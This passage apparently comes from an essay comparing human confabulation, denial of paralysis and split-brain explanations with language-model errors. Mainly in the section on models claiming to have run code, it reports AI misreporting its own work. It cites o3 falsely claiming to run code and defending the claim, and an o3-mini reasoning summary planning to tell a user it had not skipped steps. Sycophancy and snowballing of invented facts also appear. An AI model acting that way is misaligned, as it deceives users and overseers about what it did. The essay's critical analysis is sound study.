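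Clinicians use neither test. They count a false memory as a confabulation whether or not the patient repeats it. If persistence is the point of comparison, the newer definition is closer to the patients who insist on a story for weeks, because they seem to have a "stable belief". Arbitrariness also fits patients poorly, because many of their false answers come from habits and real events. But Kim and colleagues explain persistence by knowledge that the model lacks or can't access, which is a doubtful explanation for why a grown woman would keep saying she couldn't go to school.

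They acknowledge that their test also has a bias. It classifies an error as a semantic illusion if even one of dozens of attempts gives the right answer, and later wrong answers cannot change that label. The share of confabulations can therefore only fall as researchers add rephrasings, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. In practice, the labels were fairly stable after about ten rephrasings.

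### Contradicting the speaker

Repeating a question does not show the speaker that the answer was wrong. Atlas of Science's *Confabulation what is associated with its rise and fall*, a summary of a study of 24 confabulating patients, reports that such patients do not realise they are mistaken even when someone points it out. Some answer an objection with another false statement, as Henry did when he said that his children were adopted.

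Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, suggest that relatives have so little success correcting patients because they rarely have conclusive proof, the patient's story often contains some truth, and the patient may trust a relative less than a therapist. Triviño and colleagues add that unsystematic confrontation sometimes increases confabulation.

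A language model can fail in the opposite direction, by giving up a right answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's mistaken view. An apology naturally follows an objection, and training on people's ratings may make agreement even more likely. So a model that withdraws an invented birthday after "Are you sure?" has not necessarily detected an error. To find out whether it has, an experimenter would have to object to right and wrong answers equally often and see whether the model withdraws the wrong ones more often.

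The same control would be useful with patients, because an examiner can pressure them too, as Mercer's examiner did. A patient who finally agrees that his children are not adopted may be agreeing only because he is tired of the conversation.

### Acting on the answer

Some patients also act on their confabulations. Nahum and colleagues report that ten patients in the 2012 study did so. Five repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, another tried to leave for the airport because he thought he had a plane to catch, and a woman repeatedly prepared for dinner guests. Schnider describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm burst, who was sure that she worked there. She kept walking out of her own therapy sessions to see her patients.

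She never found any patients waiting, but this did not change her mind. Nahum and colleagues tested whether people like her have a general difficulty with extinction, which is learning from an expected event that fails to happen. In their task, participants repeatedly see the same two faces and predict which one will have a black disk on its nose. The examiner explains beforehand that the disk normally stays with the same face but will occasionally be missing, which means it has moved to the other face. After four to six correct choices, the disk fails to appear, and the participant should choose the other face next time.

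After choosing a face and finding no disk, patients who acted on their confabulations chose the same face again 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other amnesic patients. Random choice would produce this error about half the time, so the confabulating patients were not simply confused by the task. Poor memory alone does not explain the error either, because all the patients had severe amnesia and they had found the disk missing only seconds earlier.

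The error rate, combined with a test of delayed recall, correctly identified all ten patients who acted on their confabulations and 89 per cent of the others. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, since the researchers chose the best combination of measures and tested it on the same patients. The groups also differed, though less clearly, in how often they abandoned a face that had just been right. In the researchers' earlier study with a similar task, the groups had learned the original association equally well.

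Animal evidence makes the explanation more plausible. In monkeys, damage to the corresponding rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex impairs extinction, while damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes does not. Some cells in this area fire specifically when an expected reward fails to arrive. A missing disk is a much simpler disappointment than an empty waiting room, which a person can explain away. But patients who made more errors with the faces were also more disoriented about time, place and circumstances (a correlation of −0.79 with the orientation score), so the task seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory.

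A language model can also act if developers connect it to software that carries out its commands, a system they call an agent. If an agent makes up a figure in the first step of a task, the network computes every later step from text that includes that figure. According to Kim and colleagues, models tend to "snowball" false information in this way. They elaborate on a flawed premise to stay consistent with it, and often fail to retract it during step-by-step reasoning. Henry's account of his adopted children is a fair human comparison.

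Clinicians treat a patient's actions as evidence of belief, because a person who was only covering a gap in memory would have no reason to act on the false answer, for example by packing a suitcase. An AI agent's actions are weaker evidence of belief. The network produces claims and commands by the same process, so a command adds little evidence beyond the claim.

An agent meets something like the missing disk when it tries to open a file it has invented and the computer returns an error message, which also enters the text. Counting how often an agent immediately repeats a step that has failed would be a much closer counterpart to the experiment with the faces than any quiz. However, an invented figure in a report causes no error message, so the agent could keep relying on it without ever meeting a contradiction.

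### Recovery without treatment

Most patients who act on their confabulations eventually stop. Schnider's group re-examined eight such patients 18 months after the illness began, and seven eventually stopped (*Recovery from spontaneous confabulations parallels recovery of temporal confusion in memory*, 2000). Those with small lesions confined to the orbitofrontal cortex stopped first. Patients with damage to the basal forebrain, just behind it, continued for several months and remained amnesic. The eighth patient, who had extensive damage, was still confabulating after more than three years.

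Scores on Schnider's picture task followed this course precisely, while scores on ordinary tests of memory and executive function did not. But there were only eight patients, and a third process that recovers at the same pace could explain both changes.

Korsakoff patients also vary in how long they confabulate. Kopelman describes a 47-year-old secretary who confabulated profusely when she came into hospital but stopped within a month or so. His patient C, who thought it was 1976, kept confabulating, and Kopelman attributes the persistence to marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes.

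Dalla Barba and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant decline over a year. The two results are compatible because the groups selected different patients. Dalla Barba's 13 patients were on average 16 months past the event that caused their amnesia, and all of them still confabulated severely, so the sample would not have included people who recover early. His group also counted false answers to questions, which patients may well keep giving after they have stopped trying to leave for work.

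### Training patients to check

Many patients recover anyway, so a report that one patient improved during therapy is weak evidence for the therapy. Most of the evidence consists of such reports. Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, found 13 studies of psychological and social treatments, with a total of 132 participants. Ten were case studies. Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022), in *Interventions for confabulation*, counted ten types of intervention, most of which reduced or ended confabulation, but they rated most of the studies as poor quality. Therapists are also more likely to write up a success than a failure.

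Triviño and colleagues ran one of the few trials with a comparison group. All 20 patients, at a hospital in Granada, had confabulated for at least three months and had acted on their confabulations. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited for treatment. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and personal photographs, then recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. After each recall, the therapist went through the answers and showed the original items again, so that the patient could not dispute an error. The therapist also told patients to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

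The researchers measured the effect with new material and without feedback. The averages were:

| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Nine of the ten treated patients also stopped acting on their confabulations, while everyone on the waiting list continued. Five of the waiting-list patients then received the treatment and improved about as much.

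The trial's researchers assigned patients to groups by order of arrival and later by where they lived, not at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group. The waiting patients received no comparable attention from a therapist, so some of the benefit might have come from attention alone. The trial also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so it cannot show whether the method works for typical Korsakoff patients.

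The most surprising result is in the last column. Although the therapist had told patients not to guess, they did not leave more questions unanswered. They gave about 22 fewer false answers and about 21 more correct ones, while their scores for learning and recalling word lists stayed very poor. Patients must have been able to give at least some of the correct answers from the start, and by Kim and colleagues' definition their earlier errors on those questions would be semantic illusions, not confabulations.

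Triviño and colleagues reason that nobody could rebuild a destroyed monitoring system in three weeks. They suggest that the patients could still check their memories, but that nothing prompted them to do so because the first memory to come up felt right. This supports the part of strategic retrieval theory that attributes confabulation to a check that patients fail to make, and it is a problem for any account in which they have lost the ability to check. It is less of a problem for Schnider's account, because the filter he proposes could recover while other damage remains, but the trial did not include his picture task.

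### The same remedies for models

Abstention training for models resembles the therapist's instruction not to guess, but it tends to have a different result. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. At first, 36 per cent of the models' errors were confabulations by the study's definition. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4 per cent, and the share of errors in which the models admitted uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. The models replaced false answers with admissions of ignorance, not with correct answers as the patients in Granada did. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

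The fall from 36 to 4 per cent is partly an effect of the definition. A question stops counting as a confabulation if the model expresses uncertainty even once, under any of the instructions, even if it still answers falsely when the user asks in the ordinary way. The result does show that a model can express uncertainty about most of its persistent errors when invited to. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty missed half of the confabulations that remained.

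Checking an answer a second time works best when the errors vary. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of comparing two answers can catch a birthday that changes between attempts, but neither it nor semantic entropy can catch an error that the model repeats. Catching a repeated error requires comparing the answer with something outside the model.

Retrieval gives a model outside knowledge by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. Those that brought in outside knowledge corrected only about 20 per cent of confabulations, and the others corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suspect the rate was low because the added material often did not contain the fact the model lacked.

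Diaries and memory books serve a similar purpose for patients. Brooks describes a 51-year-old man, treated by Burgess and McNeil, who learned over five weeks to check his beliefs against a diary. He stopped acting on his confabulations, and the arguments with his wife ended. Fish and Forrester gave a 24-year-old man a checklist for working out, like Sherlock Holmes, whether an event had really happened. He became less confused and distressed. External aids can also help without changing the confabulation. Mills and colleagues treated a group of patients with planners and practice at everyday tasks. The patients needed less supervision, although 8 of 13 still confabulated.

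Some therapists do not confront the patient with evidence. Fotopoulou treated a 19-year-old man whose confabulations were often violent, and advised staff and family to be curious about the stories instead of contradicting them. His distress and aggression decreased. This approach has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot because it addresses what the story means to the patient.

The effect of feedback lasts longer in patients than one might expect in people with amnesia. Three of the treated patients in Granada averaged 14.7 confabulations when they returned after three months, about half as many as before treatment. Correcting a chatbot does not change the model's weights, so the correction affects only the rest of that conversation unless the product saves a note of it or the developers later use it in training.

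Retrieval has an advantage over a diary because the software can put the right page in front of the model every time, whereas a patient has to decide to look. Triviño and colleagues chose not to use diaries partly because patients who do not believe that anything is wrong with their memory see no use in keeping one.

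## Patients who deny a deficit and models that misstate what they can do

Some amnesic patients think their memory is fine, which is not very surprising because nobody can see a gap in their own memory. But some patients also deny that their arm is paralysed, even though it is in plain view. In 1914 the French neurologist Joseph Babinski described two people who had lost the use of the left arm and leg after a stroke in the right side of the brain. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025) quotes his remark that they "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis. He named the condition anosognosia, from the Greek for not knowing about an illness. Babinski left open whether the patients really did not know, and researchers still disagree about that.

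*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes one such patient, CR, who always claimed that her left arm moved without any problem. When asked to perform an action with it, she tried and, after a few seconds, seemed satisfied with the result. In *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind* (2005), a newspaper report by Sandra Blakeslee, a man tells the Turin neuroscientist Anna Berti that his motionless arm is hers. When she shows him that she has only two hands, he replies, "You have three wrists. You should have three hands."

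In Anton's syndrome, a rare condition, patients have working eyes but are blind because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, yet they insist that they can see. Neuroscience News summarises a study of 267 brain lesions that had caused weakness or loss of vision, with or without the patient's awareness. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis were each linked to a separate brain network, but they also shared one that converged on the hippocampus and the precuneus, two regions involved in memory. Patients who deny a deficit may therefore share a problem with amnesic patients, perhaps difficulty remembering evidence of their failures, though a map of brain connections cannot establish what the problem is.

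### Grading denial

Examiners commonly grade denial of paralysis from 0 to 3 on a scale that Edoardo Bisiach introduced. The grade depends on how much it takes for the patient to acknowledge the problem, and doctors usually count grades 2 and 3 as anosognosia. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, used the scale on patients in two Swiss hospitals who had a weak or paralysed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. The percentages at each grade were:

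| Grade | When the patient acknowledges the problem | About 3 days after the stroke (50 patients) | About 1 week (44) | About 6 months or more (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | After a general question | 50 | 57 | 89 |
| 1 | After a question about the arm | 18 | 25 | 6 |
| 2 | After trying to move it for the examiner | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | Not even then | 18 | 7 | 5 |

Anosognosia fell from 32 per cent to 18 per cent and then to 5 per cent, which was a single patient. Only 14 people took part in all three examinations, and by the last one, five of the 19 had regained almost normal strength, so they no longer had any paralysis to deny.

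The early figures also leave out patients who were too confused to test, and those with left-hemisphere strokes because many of them have trouble with language. These language problems may also have led doctors to underestimate how often left-hemisphere damage causes anosognosia, according to a 2026 review, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*.

Vocat and colleagues also asked patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could do tasks such as combing their hair with the left hand or opening a bottle with both hands. A few days after the stroke, 69 per cent overrated themselves before trying the tasks, 54 per cent just after trying, and 47 per cent 15 minutes later. Nobody overrated the healthy right hand. Patients were also fairly good at estimating how many words they could produce in a minute, and their accuracy was unrelated to whether they denied their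 paralysis, so the problem was not a general inability to judge themselves.

### A plan mistaken for a movement

The most detailed theory of anosognosia starts from how a healthy brain tracks movement, which *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) describes. To raise an arm, the brain forms a plan and sends commands to the muscles. It uses a copy of those commands to predict what the movement will feel like. A process called the comparator then checks the prediction against the signals returning from the body. As long as the two roughly agree, the sense of having moved comes mainly from the prediction. Healthy people therefore notice large errors but miss small ones, such as a hand drifting slightly off course.

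When the arm is paralysed, the error is very large. According to this theory, a patient with anosognosia still plans the movement and predicts its effects, and the prediction produces the usual feeling of having moved, which nothing then corrects. Chris Frith and colleagues suggested that the correcting signals never arrive, because the patient has lost sensation in the arm or has neglect, a common result of right-hemisphere strokes in which patients ignore the left side of space. Berti thinks the stroke has damaged the comparator itself.

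Kenneth Heilman had earlier proposed almost the opposite, that patients form no plan to move, so the comparator has nothing to compare with what happened. This could explain why a patient never discovers the paralysis, but not why CR looked satisfied with a movement she had not made. Recordings of muscle activity support both accounts, but each comes from a single patient. In one patient, the chest muscles showed no activity when he tried to squeeze with the weak hand, though Berti's group doubts that he was fully paralysed. In the other, a muscle at the back of the neck tensed as it would for a real reach.

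Brain scans gave Berti's version some support. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, compared the lesions of patients with left-sided paralysis. According to Blakeslee, 12 of the 30 patients had neglect only, 17 had neglect and denial, and one had denial only. Denial was associated with damage to areas that programme movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, and to the motor and somatosensory cortex. A neighbouring area that is active when people imagine a movement was mostly undamaged. If that area produces the feeling of moving and the damaged areas normally check that feeling, this could explain the patients' claims.

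Berti and colleagues also suggested that the network that controls a function may be the one that monitors it. A stroke could then ruin only a patient's judgement of their left arm. However, Vocat and colleagues found that damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, contributed most to denial in the first few days, and that premotor damage contributed only a week later.

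### The rubber hand

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) ran a more direct test in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, with eight patients who had a paralysed left arm, four of whom had anosognosia. Each patient saw a lifelike rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. In some trials the patient tried to move the hand, in others they expected the experimenter to move it, and in others no movement was due. The patient then said whether the hand had moved. When it had stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were likely to say that they had moved it if they had tried to, but not if they had expected the experimenter to move it. The other four did not claim to have moved a motionless hand.

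The study's statistic, U = 16, is the highest possible value for two groups of four, meaning that every patient with anosognosia showed the effect more strongly than every patient without it. The reported chance probability, less than 0.001, looks too small. There are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, so if the test ranked the eight patients, this exact separation would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.014, which is still a clear result for such a small study.

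The experiment also counts against neglect and a general blindness to contradictions as explanations. The patients correctly saw that the hand was still when they expected someone else to move it, but got it wrong when they had meant to move it themselves.

The plan to move the paralysed hand also affects the healthy one. When people draw straight lines with the right hand while drawing circles with the left, the lines tend to bulge into ovals. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) blindfolded three patients with anosognosia and asked them to do both. Their left hands did not move, but their right-hand lines bulged about as much as those of ten healthy people. Five patients who knew they were paralysed did not show the effect. When a patient with anosognosia wrongly says she is drawing a circle, her brain is still planning the movement.

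### Why the belief survives the evidence

The motor theory explains a wrong answer to "Did your hand just move?" better than it explains a belief that lasts for weeks. Over that time, patients may get evidence of their paralysis that does not depend on a comparator, such as falling when they get out of bed, needing a wheelchair, or hearing about the paralysis from their doctor and family. The theory also can't easily explain Anton's syndrome, because a blind patient who claims to see has not planned a movement.

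In 2005, Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart applied a two-factor theory of delusions to anosognosia. On their account, the patient first loses the normal experience of being paralysed, perhaps because of lost sensation, neglect, or a prediction that feels like a movement. The patient goes on believing that the arm works, as it had all their life. Most people would soon work out the truth from what they saw and what others told them, but the patient has also lost the ability to evaluate a belief and reject it. Both problems are necessary, because the first leads to the mistake and the second stops the patient from correcting it. Strategic retrieval theory gives a similar two-part explanation of CA's sore throat.

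Missing sensation is clearly not enough by itself to cause denial. Vocat and colleagues found eight patients who had lost all sense of the left arm's position but immediately acknowledged their paralysis. Anosognosia was more common when problems combined. In the first few days, 14 of 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of position sense showed it, apparently counting mild forms, against 8 of 16 with one of these problems and 2 of 14 with neither. But both problems affect what the patient experiences, so this does not confirm that belief evaluation has failed. Denial was related to disorientation, but not to performance on the tests that required flexible thinking, which come closest to measuring belief evaluation.

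In a much larger study, *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) analysed the scans of 174 stroke patients with a paralysed or very weak left arm, 95 of whom had anosognosia. Damage to three networks best predicted the condition, and damage to any one of them was not enough. One network monitors movement, one supports emotion and memories about oneself, and one draws attention to whatever matters at the moment. Pacella and colleagues conclude that faulty motor monitoring has to combine with a failure to update beliefs. They inferred that failure from where the damage was and did not test how these patients updated their beliefs.

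The two-factor theory has a reasonable explanation for why some patients deny a paralysed arm but admit to a paralysed leg, even though a patient who cannot evaluate beliefs might be expected to believe all sorts of false things. If the patient feels the leg's paralysis normally, no false belief about the leg arises, so the faulty evaluation makes no difference there.

### Denial as self-protection

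An older explanation is that patients deny a deficit because the truth is too painful. In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that everyone has a motive to deny illness and that anosognosia is an unconscious defence. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they asked patients' relatives and found that those with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it before they became ill.

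Later studies did not find a personality typical of patients who deny a deficit. In the Swiss patients, denial was unrelated to optimism or to the mood they reported. Two other facts are hard to explain if denial is a psychological defence. Paralysis from damage to nerves outside the brain must be just as frightening, but it almost never leads to denial. Cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can briefly make denial disappear.

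Emotion still seems to matter. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) measured patients' awareness after putting them into a positive or negative emotional state. Only the negative state improved awareness. If patients denied their paralysis to keep distress away, more distress should produce more denial. The result fits better with the idea that unpleasant feelings help people notice that something is wrong, and that these patients have too few of them. Nurses in the Swiss study also rated patients with anosognosia as less worried than the others. But an experiment on passing moods cannot rule out that a wish helps sustain the belief once brain damage has produced it.

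### Patients who know more than they admit

Some patients who say they can walk stay in bed, while others try to get up despite admitting that they are paralysed. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found in 2004 that the wording of a question can matter as much as its content. Patients who overrated their own walking answered more accurately when the examiner asked, in effect, "How well could I walk if I were in your state?", although this requires the same knowledge of the patient's condition as a question about the patient's own walking. Asking whether the arm was ever "naughty" could also get a different answer from a neutral question about weakness.

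Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, looked for hidden knowledge of paralysis in patients who denied being paralysed. Patients had to complete sentences without using the obvious last word. Those with anosognosia denied that sentences about disability had anything to do with them, yet these sentences slowed them more than they slowed patients who knew they were paralysed. In an account from King's College London, Fotopoulou attributes this split between knowledge and denial to damage, mainly in the front of the insula, that stops patients from combining memories and emotions into a stable awareness of themselves.

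Some patients who deny their paralysis show some awareness of it. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011) reports signs of implicit awareness in five of twelve such patients. Three others became aware of the paralysis when they attempted an action.

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou recount a case that Fotopoulou's group described in 2009, in which a woman with severe anosognosia recovered awareness after watching a video of herself. The video showed her upper body, including both arms, while an examiner asked why she was in hospital, whether she could move her left arm, and whether she would reach for the examiner's hand with it. She reached with her right arm, and when the examiner asked for the left, she did nothing. After watching this, she immediately acknowledged the paralysis, and the change was permanent. Her mood also worsened. She later said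 that throughout her denial she had kept hoping she could move.

The motor theory can explain this recovery, because a patient watching a recording is not trying to move, so no prediction conflicts with what she sees. The video also gave her an outside view of herself, as Marcel's second question did. Her awareness returned completely, so nobody could test which of the two had mattered. Denial often fades without treatment, but a recovery this sudden is unlikely to be a coincidence. Her remark about hoping is some evidence for a motive, although people are not always right about their own past reasons.

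In some patients, the brain has information about the paralysis that affects reaction times, behaviour and answers to indirect questions, but not answers to direct questions about themselves. It is therefore too simple to say that these patients do not know they are paralysed. They differ from someone who never received the information, but this does not make them liars. A slow response requires only that something in the brain has registered the paralysis. Whether that amounts to a belief, and so bears on their sincerity, is a philosophical question.

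### Models that claim to have run code

Language models also make false statements about what they have done. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of OpenAI's o3 that it tested could not run code but often claimed to have done so, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. The model also defended such claims when challenged. After a user pointed out that a number it had given as prime was not prime, it blamed a mistake in copying the number from one window to another. Henry defended his answer about his marriage in much the same way.

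Transluce suggested that missing information might be part of the cause. Models like o3 produce a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and the software removed that reasoning from the conversation afterwards. If a user then asked how the model had found its number, the model no longer had a record of its reasoning. This is a fair counterpart to the patient's missing experience. An accurate reply would have been that no record was available, but the model had learned from people's explanations, and most people who explain how they got a number do remember.

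The claim about the laptop would have been ordinary from a programmer, but it was false from o3, which had never had a computer. A patient with anosognosia, by contrast, describes a body that worked until the stroke. Training may have given o3 something closer to a lost ability. OpenAI's system card for o3 (2025) covers the released version, which could run Python. Transluce suggested, only as a hypothesis, that a model that learned to solve problems with that tool might still claim to use it when it is missing. Whether "I ran the code" is true depends on the software around the network as well as the network itself, so the sentence could be true in one product and false in another.

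The patient's claim misreports a real plan, since the planned circle bends the line that the other hand draws. Nothing in the model cases corresponds to that plan. A model with tools does have a rough equivalent, because it can produce a command that never runs. But the model that Transluce tested had no tool to send a command to, and there is no evidence that its claims came from trying to issue one.

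Some false claims appear to come from a model that did have the relevant information. Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover told o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to test a seven-digit number for factors without skipping steps. In one conversation, according to a summary of its reasoning, the model noted that it had skipped steps and then that it would tell the user it had not. It also wrongly called the number prime (6,340,427 is 1,861 times 3,407). Halstead and Westover say they picked this example because it was so blatant. In other attempts, the model often gave the same assurance without such an admission.

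This resembles the case of patients whose brains register a paralysis they deny, but it is more serious because o3-mini's summary described a plan to mislead, which a patient's slow reaction to a sentence about disability does not. Such cases seem to be uncommon. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a report on AI agents whose emails contained many errors and fabrications, says that models rarely state an intention to lie in their reasoning and far more often make convenient false claims whose origin is unclear. An unfounded claim to have run code therefore doesn't prove deceit, and without seeing the model's reasoning or examining its network, a reader usually cannot tell whether the model meant to deceive.

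### Predicting success

Claims about future performance are easier to study, because researchers can ask a model for the probability that it will succeed and then let it try. Vocat and colleagues similarly asked patients to rate an action before attempting it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a 2025 review, describes a similar pattern in patients, who judged the relative difficulty of everyday tasks as accurately as healthy people did but misjudged their own ability to do them.

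Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict, from the description alone, whether they would complete a task that required typing commands into a computer. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell less than their performance did. Models can be overconfident even after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated a 77 per cent success rate on tasks it had finished, but the true rate was 22 per cent.

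Healthy people are overconfident too, so these gaps alone do not make a model resemble a patient. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models judged their own trivia answers about as well as people did, or better. The patients' mistake was also much narrower. They overrated their left arm but judged their right hand correctly, whereas the models were too optimistic about whole sets of tasks.

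The response to failure is a better comparison. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They picked the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would break even on average. They told the model the result each time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all the contracts and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cautious and was accepting only about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at predicting which tasks it could do. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, despite a record of failing half the time.

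The researchers also had ten models work through 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. By contrast, the share of Swiss patients who overrated themselves fell from 69 to 47 per cent after they had tried, but they had more to learn from than the models did. An arm that does not move fails in front of the patient, while a faulty program can look finished until someone runs the right test.

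Across the contracts, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, and they took bad contracts because those estimates were too high. In that respect they resemble a patient who tries to walk because he believes he can, more than one who says he can but stays in bed. More accurate estimates should therefore lead to better decisions, and accuracy depends partly on how the question is asked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that models gave better estimates when adversarial prompts told them to look for faults in the work, though this reduced their overconfidence without removing it. Marcel's patients were also more accurate when the question was not about what they themselves could do.

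## Split-brain patients and invented explanations of one's own behaviour

People can be wrong about why they did something even when, unlike a patient who denies a paralysis, they describe the action correctly. The most famous examples come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading between them. Smaller connections usually survive the operation, as do the deep brain structures that serve both sides.

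The surgery changes everyday life surprisingly little. *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes patients who converse sensibly, keep up their friendships and often hold a job. They also report feeling no different. Their odd explanations appear mostly in laboratory tests that give one hemisphere information the other lacks.

### How to show a picture to one hemisphere

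What a person sees on one side of the point they are looking at goes to the hemisphere on the opposite side. To show a picture to only one hemisphere, the experimenter asks the patient to stare at a dot and flashes the picture on one side of it. Covering one eye would not work, because each eye sends information to both hemispheres. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used a slide projector with an electronic shutter that showed each picture for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the patient to look across at it. In a healthy person, the corpus callosum would pass the information to the other hemisphere anyway.

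Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand, so the experimenter can compare the patient's speech, which comes from the left hemisphere, with what the left hand does. Michael Gazzaniga, who began this work with Roger Sperry in the 1960s, describes the usual result in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). When a picture appeared on the left, patients said they had seen nothing but could easily point to a similar object.

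### The chicken and the shovel

Patient P.S. was a right-handed boy who had his first severe convulsions at about age two. Surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. In his most famous trial, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Each card went with the picture shown to the hemisphere that controlled that hand.

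The experimenter then asked him why he had picked those cards. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a review of how the two hemispheres reason, P.S. began his answer with "Oh, that's simple". He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was right about the claw but wrong about the shovel, which his left hand had chosen to go with the snow scene that his speaking hemisphere had never received. An accurate answer would have been that he did not know why he chose the shovel.

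Gazzaniga and LeDoux explained this with a hypothetical system in the left hemisphere called the interpreter. It looks for the causes of events, including the person's own actions, and builds a plausible account from whatever information the left hemisphere has. Here that information was a claw, a chicken and a hand pointing at a shovel, and a dirty chicken shed connects all three. Gazzaniga believes the interpreter works the same way in everyone and may produce our feeling of being a single person. On this view, the habit of explaining was there before the surgery, which only cut the interpreter off from information about the real cause.

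### Reported examples and counted trials

Researchers have reported several similar cases. Patient J.W. saw a bell tower on his left and then pointed to a bell among four musical instruments. Corballis (2003), in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter*, reports that J.W. explained his choice by saying he "must have heard a bell ringing" on his way into the laboratory. When another patient's right hemisphere received the command to stand, he stood up and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. A third drew a smiling face after the word "smile" went to one hemisphere and "face" to the other. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?"

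These are not equally good examples of confabulation. The reply about the sad face is closer to a joke than to a claim about causes. J.W.'s "must have" shows that he was working out a likely reason, and he may not have believed he remembered a bell. The man who stood up gave a definite reason. He may have been thirsty, but he stood up because of the command.

None of these accounts reports how often patients answered such a question with "I don't know", so readers cannot tell whether patients nearly always invent a reason or whether the researchers reported their most striking cases. A recent example has the same weakness. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a woman, TJ, to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her right hand, she could not even arrange the blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her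 vision. She then quickly copied most of the patterns with her left hand. The researchers call this compelling but anecdotal, because she had attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

P.S. was also unusual because his right hemisphere, though it could not speak, understood language better than any earlier split-brain patient's and could spell answers with Scrabble letters. When the researchers asked it what job he would pick, it spelled "automobile race", although P.S. usually said aloud that he would be a draughtsman. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed what is possible in a right hemisphere rather than what is typical. If someone had asked his right hemisphere about the shovel, it might well have spelled "snow".

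There are proper counts for a related tendency, looking for patterns where there are none. The psychologist George Wolford had people guess whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. The order was random, but the light appeared at the top 80 per cent of the time, so anyone who always guessed "top" would be right 80 per cent of the time. People try to work out the sequence instead. If they end up guessing "top" on 80 per cent of the trials, they will be right this often:

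0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They scored 68 per cent. According to Scientific American, the right hemisphere keeps choosing "top", as rats do, while the left keeps trying to work out the sequence and always has a theory when asked. This suggests that the hemispheres differ in how they look for patterns. It is weaker evidence about how people explain their own actions, because the task is about a light rather than the person's own behaviour.

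### One mind or two

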